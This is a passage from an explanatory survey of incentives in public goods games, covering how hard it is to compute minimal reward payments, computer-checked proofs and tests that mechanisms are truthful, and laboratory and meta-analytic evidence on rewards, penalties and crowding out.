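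Other results also needed correcting. Monderer and Tennenholtz had given a fast method for a variant in which every acceptable choice must remain reasonable for the players. Eidenbenz and colleagues showed that it does not always find the cheapest payments, and Chen and colleagues proved that the variant is NP-hard too. Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in Eidenbenz and colleagues' method for small games and repaired it for a large class of those games. Deng and colleagues had called the original problem NP-complete, which also requires that proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has published a proof that they can, because the payments could be numbers too long to write down efficiently.

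Some useful cases can still be solved efficiently. Schwartzbach shows that when players move in turn and see all earlier moves, a computer can find the smallest suitable deposits in time polynomial in the size of the game. Deng and colleagues give a fast method for games in which each player gains more from raising their own action when others raise theirs, such as the earlier game with a rising multiplier. Their method limits the largest payment to any one player, rather than the total.

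### Proofs and tests for complicated rules

Researchers have developed ways to verify incentives by computer when rules are too complicated to check case by case. Most of this work checks whether auctions and rules for allocating goods or places are truthful, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. None of the three methods below was designed for rewards in public goods games, but truthfulness, like the condition for contributing, requires that one choice be best whatever the others do.

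One approach is to use only rules that are easy to check. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, note that checking an arbitrary rule is typically extremely hard and can even be undecidable, meaning no program can do it in every case. They study where to place a facility on a line when each person reports a location and wants the facility as near as possible.

Averaging the reports isn't truthful. If three people are at 0, 3 and 9, the average is 4, but the person at 3 can move the site to 3 by reporting 0. With the median, the middle report, nobody can gain by lying. Brânzei and Procaccia write each rule as a tree of comparisons between reports, with a formula for the site at the end of each branch. For each person and each pair of branches, their program checks whether a lie could move the result from one branch to the other and bring the site closer to that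 person.

The time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of people. If the rule is restricted to small trees and makes no random choices, the total distance people travel can be worse than the best possible by a factor that grows almost in proportion to their number. If the rule can pick among trees at random, it can come as close to the best total as the designer likes.

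A second approach leaves the rule as it is and supplies a proof that a computer can check. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) takes this approach, partly because of reports from Denver and New Orleans. Officials there had told parents that their best strategy was to list schools in their true order of preference, but few parents trusted the advice. In a similar system for psychology students in Israel, nearly 20 per cent of applicants obviously misreported their preferences.

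Barthe and colleagues suggest that the designer, who understands the rule, should build a formal proof and send it to the participants. Their computers can then check it, so they don't have to follow the argument themselves. The proof compares two runs of the same program, one in which a person tells the truth and one in which the person reports anything else. It must show that the person earns at least as much by telling the truth.

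Using this method, the researchers verified a procedure that turns almost any method of allocating goods into one in which participants do best on average by being honest. The procedure includes the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Software produced most of the proof, but the researchers had to complete several difficult steps by hand. A participant still has to trust the program that checks the proof and know that the organiser is running the rule the proof describes.

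Recent projects have brought such proofs to other games and to published economic theory. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a trading card game with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. A separate program proposes possible equilibria, and Lean checks them using exact fractions, so the proofs don't depend on that program being correct. *EconCSLib* (2026) uses AI to translate papers in economics and computation into Lean. This work found that a bound in one of the papers was missing a factor of 2, and the corrected version was proved in Lean.

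The third approach is for an agent who cannot see the rule. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) shows how to test an auction from outside by submitting bids and looking at the results. The test uses a theorem by Roger Myerson that an allocation can be made truthful with suitable payments exactly when raising a bid never gets the bidder less. It sets everyone's bids at random, changes one person's bid and looks for a case where the higher bid wins less.

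An exact test of whether a rule is truthful would have to find even a single violation among all possible combinations of bids. For n bidders with two possible bids each, this takes on the order of 2^n queries. Milionis and Pires instead test for rules that are far from truthful, meaning that the results would have to change for at least a fraction ε of the combinations to make the rule truthful. This takes roughly n/ε queries, ignoring smaller factors. With 20 bidders and ε = 0.01, that is about 2,000 queries instead of about a million.

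The test never rejects a truthful rule, but a rule that passes may still violate truthfulness in rare cases. Passing may be enough for a bidder who expects ordinary bids from the others. A contributor who compares a reliable fixed reward with the gap gets a stronger guarantee, one that holds in every case.

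## What experiments with people found

In theory, a reward above the gap leads every player who cares only about money to contribute, and a reward below it changes nothing. People in laboratory experiments are less predictable. They contribute a good deal without any reward, contribute less as the game repeats, and consider what others do as well as their own earnings.

### Rewards set by a rule

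Falkinger's scheme rewards members who contribute more than the others' average and charges those who contribute less. It makes a good test because the experimenter knows exactly how large the reward is. Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues tried it in 2000 with several group sizes and kinds of payoff. In one version, groups of four played a game in which each further point a player keeps earns less than the one before. Bracht and colleagues later used the same game with pairs.

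Someone who considers only their own earnings again contributes 10 of their 50 points, but a group of four earns the most if everyone contributes 40. The scheme refunded two thirds of each extra point. At a contribution of 30, one more point gives up 3 in the private account and brings back 1 from the public one, and the refund of 2 makes up the difference. The refund therefore covered the loss from contributing only up to the thirtieth point. Contributions rose at once and, according to Bracht and colleagues, were unusually close to the equilibrium.

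Bracht and colleagues ran their own version with 84 people in fixed pairs, who played 20 rounds without a reward and 20 with one. Some pairs had a refund of one third and others a refund of 9/19. A third set used a version of Varian's compensation mechanism, in which each player first offers to pay part of the other's contribution. The table shows the two players' combined contribution. The predicted total without a reward is 20, and the best total for the pair is 40.

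| Reward | Predicted total | Last five rounds without it | First five rounds with it | Last five rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 1/3 | 30 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Refund of 9/19 | 38 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Compensation mechanism | 40 | 24.4 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

Under both refunds, pairs started well above the predicted total and ended close to it. With the larger refund, pairs at first contributed more than was best for them jointly. With either the smaller refund or the compensation mechanism, most of the initial jump came from restarting the game, since these pairs had also begun the unrewarded rounds at about 35.5. The smaller refund made a statistically significant difference only in the last ten rounds, and the compensation mechanism only in the last five.

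The compensation mechanism did worse than the theory predicts, perhaps because it is harder to play. Participants found it difficult to make two decisions and work out how the other player would respond to their offer. It had done better in a simpler game. When Andreoni and Varian added it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in 1999, cooperation rose from one third to two thirds.

A rule can also promise a large reward to too few people. Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game with institutional incentives*, analysed ten experiments with 792 participants. Groups of four played 50 rounds. Each player had 20 units per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member. A player who contributed all 20 units therefore lost 12 by doing so, before any reward or punishment. In each round, an institution rewarded one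 member, punished one member or did both, based on their contributions. The reward or punishment was 20 units in some experiments and between 16 and 25.6 in others.

A reward of 20 more than makes up for the 12 that one person loses by contributing everything, but it cannot cover the 48 that four contributors lose together. If all four contribute everything and each is equally likely to be chosen, the reward is worth 5 to each on average, less than the 12 each loses. A penalty of 20 works better in such a group, because a lone free rider who is sure to be punished loses more than the 12 saved. The results fit this reasoning. Rewards alone did not raise contributions significantly compared with no incentives, while penalties did. Combining rewards and penalties worked best, and contributions grew over the 50 rounds only in that condition.

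Dong and colleagues also tried to explain each player's contribution by the player's own contribution in the previous round, the other three players' average contribution in that round, and any reward or penalty the player had just received. Rewards and penalties had almost no effect; a reward of 20 changed a player's next contribution by less than 1 on average. The others' average contribution had a similar weight in all the experiments, from 0.52 to 0.55. The weight on a player's own previous contribution was larger in groups with penalties, which kept contributions from falling.

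This result is compatible with people responding to incentives, because the analysis measures how they react after a payment arrives, whereas the condition on rewards concerns what they expect before they choose. Dong and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of a reward or penalty can raise contributions. Rewarded players often contributed less in the next round because they had usually given more than the rest of the group and were moving back towards the average. The result is a stronger objection to models in which players copy the highest earner, because these players followed the others' contributions rather than their earnings.

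Neugebauer and Servátka (2017) instead divided the public good by rank, giving larger shares to the members who contributed most and smaller shares to those who contributed least. In groups that stayed together, the median contribution was the full endowment throughout the game. Because the reward comes out of the good the group produces, it needs no sponsor, but it only works for goods that can be divided unequally.

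### Rewards that members hand out

When members reward one another, the reward may not cover the gap. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, tested such rewards with 144 students in groups of four. A token was worth 10 cents to a player who kept it, or 5 cents to each member if contributed, the same return of one half as in the running example. Players had six tokens per round, so contributing all of them left a gap of 30 cents. After ten ordinary rounds, some groups played ten more in which each player received six extra tokens and could give them to other members. The giver lost 10 cents per token and the recipient gained 10.

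At first players gave away 41 per cent of these tokens, or about 25 cents each. Even if all this money had depended on contributing, it would not have covered the gap in a group where everyone contributed fully. By the last round players gave away 3 per cent, less than 2 cents each. Contributions were higher than in groups without rewards for most of the ten rounds, but they fell steeply from the seventh round and ended slightly lower than in those groups.

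Players contributed about one more token in the next round for each reward token they received, while a one-token penalty added only about a tenth of a token. But members stopped paying the rewards, as the theory of second-order free riding predicts. Penalties lasted longer, and groups that could use them kept contributing more than half of their tokens. Groups that could use both rewards and penalties contributed and earned the most.

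Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, avoided this problem by taxing each player's income from the public goods game at 20 per cent and letting the players decide who would receive the money. Each player had 30 points to distribute among the other three members, and the tax revenue was divided in proportion to the points received. No player could keep the money, so players saved nothing by withholding a reward.

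The 64 participants, students in Beijing, played in 16 groups of four. Each player received 20 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group. Half of the groups played ten rounds without rewards and then ten with them, and the other half did the reverse.

| Order | Average contribution without rewards | Average contribution with rewards |
|---|---|---|
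| Without rewards first | 9.25 | 14.39 |
| With rewards first | 6.58 | 10.71 |

Contributions fell from round to round without rewards and rose slightly with them. Yang and colleagues report that people contributed about 70 per cent of their endowment when rewards were available, but only the groups that began without rewards reached that level. The groups that began with rewards contributed 54 per cent.

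In this game the rewards are too small to make full contribution an equilibrium. Suppose that all four players contribute x and share the rewards equally. Each gets back what they paid in tax and ends with 20 + 0.6x. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute x has 20 + 1.2x before tax and keeps 80 per cent of it. If the others punish this by giving the player no points, the player ends with 16 + 0.96x. Contributing is at least as good only if

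20 + 0.6x ≥ 16 + 0.96x

which means that x can be at most 11.1. At full contribution, a free rider saves 9.60 after tax and loses rewards worth only 6.40.

The groups that averaged 14.39 were therefore above the highest level that an equilibrium can support. This does not contradict the condition, which applies to players who compare earnings exactly, but it shows that real groups can keep contributing when the reward falls somewhat short. At an average of 14.39, a player who stopped contributing would have gained only about 1.2 per round, or 4 per cent. A player who gave one unit less saved 0.48 after tax but lost about 0.7 in rewards on average, because members gave most of their points to the highest contributors. Players who tried small changes would have learned to contribute more, and only those who stopped contributing completely would have found that free riding was profitable.

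Yang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to conditional cooperation, the tendency to contribute more when others do. They classified 27 of the 64 players as mostly moving their contributions towards the group's average, 8 as steady cooperators and 7 as steady free riders, and could not classify the rest. In their model, people who earn less than the rest of the group cut their contributions. Without rewards, the highest contributors earned the least, so they gave less and the others followed. With rewards, the highest contributors earned about as much as everyone else and had no such reason to cut back.

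Yang and colleagues' experiment was small, and each group had rewards for only ten rounds. It can still be compared with the experiments of Dong and colleagues, which used the same group size and multiplier. In the groups that averaged 14.39, the tax raised about 23 units per round, little more than the 20 that the institution paid to a single member in many of Dong and colleagues' groups. Similar sums had very different effects. In Yang and colleagues' groups, the money went to several contributors at once, and each one's share grew with the amount they had given.

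*Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* (2025) compares an authority that hands out rewards with members who reward one another, when nobody can observe contributions perfectly. Groups generally cooperated most under the authority, and participants strongly preferred it, but groups whose members rewarded one another were the most economically efficient.

Members can also reward contributions that are bad for the group. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, 33 groups of four played a game in which each contribution lowered the group's total earnings. The average contribution was 3.88 without rewards or punishment, 7.19 when members could reward one another and 10.77 when they could also punish one another. Groups with rewards still earned more, 40.56 against 29.22, because members gained more from exchanging rewards than they lost by contributing.

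### Pooled evidence

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 results from social dilemma experiments, 33 of them on rewards. On average, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and penalties raised it by 0.70, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Reward experiments | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All social dilemmas | 0.51 |
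| Public goods games | 0.34 |
| One round only | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Repeated rounds | 0.81 |
| Giving the reward was free | 0.32 |
| Giving the reward cost something | 0.97 |

Rewards worked much better in repeated games, where people can learn that contributing earns them more and can reward one another in turn. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) argued in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* that the usual experimental design suppresses the future consequences of people's current choices. In their experiment, groups of four played 50 rounds. Balliet and colleagues put the effect of rewards there at 1.41, close to the 1.61 for penalties.

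Balliet and colleagues suggest that people respond more to costly rewards because they take them as a sign that the giver cares about the group. But the categories of experiments overlap. Rewards had an effect of 0.88 in American experiments and 0.16 in Dutch ones, but every Dutch reward experiment had a single round, while most American ones had several. We can't tell from these data whether nationality, repetition or something else made the difference.

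The averages also give little information about how large a reward has to be, because Balliet and colleagues did not classify the experiments by whether the reward exceeded the gap. They averaged experiments in which the reward made contributing the dominant strategy together with experiments that offered only a token payment. The average effect of 0.34 in public goods games is therefore no evidence that rewards above the gap work poorly, or that small ones work well.

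Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) later analysed 2,340 records of cooperation in *Institutions and cooperation*, treating rewards and penalties together. According to the regression in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, if half of a group cooperated without incentives, about 58 per cent would do so with them, and about 63 per cent if the same people kept playing together. People cooperated more when their own interests conflicted less with the group's, while group size had no significant effect. The conflict weakens as the temptation not to contribute shrinks, so people appear to respond to that temptation gradually, as in the models of players who make mistakes, and not only when contributing becomes the dominant strategy.

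The largest recent experiment studied penalties. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand, Watts and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game and tested 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Penalties consistently raised contributions, but their effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. For instance, whether longer games made penalties more effective depended on whether members could communicate. Rewards do not destroy money as penalties do, so their effect on earnings may vary less, but results from a reward experiment that tests only one version of the game may not hold for other versions either.

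### When payment weakens the willingness to give

Payment can also weaken people's own reasons for contributing, which economists call crowding out. Someone who contributes out of kindness or a sense of duty may see the act as a business deal once money is involved, and may judge the payment too small. Gneezy and Rustichini described two cases in 2000. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, school pupils who collected donations without pay raised more than pupils whom the researchers paid 1 or 10 per cent of the amount collected. In *A Fine Is a Price*, day-care centres began to fine parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine.

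The effect changes the condition for a reward. Let m be the value, in money, that a player attaches to contributing for its own sake. Without a reward, the player contributes if m is above the gap G. If goodwill stays the same when a sponsor pays s, the player contributes if s + m > G, so someone with goodwill needs a smaller reward than the gap. If payment lowers goodwill to m′, the condition becomes

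s > G − m′

In the running example, where G = 5, a player with m = 3 needs a reward above 2 if payment doesn't affect goodwill, and above 4 if payment lowers it by 2. The table shows what three players would do if any payment lowered their goodwill by 2, to a minimum of zero.

| Goodwill before payment | No reward | Reward of 0.50 | Reward of 4.50 | Reward of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free ride | Free ride | Free ride | Contribute |
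| 3 | Free ride | Free ride | Contribute | Contribute |
| 6 | Contribute | Free ride | Contribute | Contribute |

A reward of 0.50 is worse than none because the one player who would have contributed without it no longer does. With a reward above 5, all three contribute, even if the payment destroys all their goodwill, because a player with no goodwill still gains by contributing. A reward above the gap fails only if people resent the payment enough to make m′ negative and the reward is too small to make up for that resentment as well.

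Goodwill may instead shrink in proportion to the payment. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish this from a drop caused by the mere presence of an incentive. If each unit paid lowers goodwill by 0.4, a player with m = 3 gains only 0.6 from each unit of the reward and needs a reward above 3.33 instead of 2 to contribute. The paper's survey of 50 experiments found that incentives often crowded out goodwill and less often strengthened it.

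Payment can also weaken the pressure that members put on each other. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, let members of a public goods game punish one another at their own expense, and paid people in some groups for contributing. Members of the paid groups punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the payments. The weaker punishment offset some of the incentive that the payments added. For example, if members would have fined a free rider 3 and now fine only 1, the first 2 units of the reward replace the lost fine.

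Balliet and colleagues, however, conclude that the gains from incentives outweigh any loss of goodwill, since both rewards and penalties raised cooperation on average. Small rewards could still reduce cooperation despite the positive average, and the effect of rewards was not statistically significant in one-round games, where goodwill has the most influence.

The evidence on what happens when payments stop is also mixed. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, groups that had started with rewards contributed 6.58 on average after losing them, compared with 9.25 in groups that had never had any. This could be crowding out, but the groups that lost rewards had also already played ten rounds, and contributions without rewards usually fall as people gain experience. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found instead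 that contributions did not immediately return to their original level after the incentives ended. The effect of rewards lasted much longer than that of penalties, which they interpret as a kind of delayed reciprocity, in which people who were treated generously keep giving.
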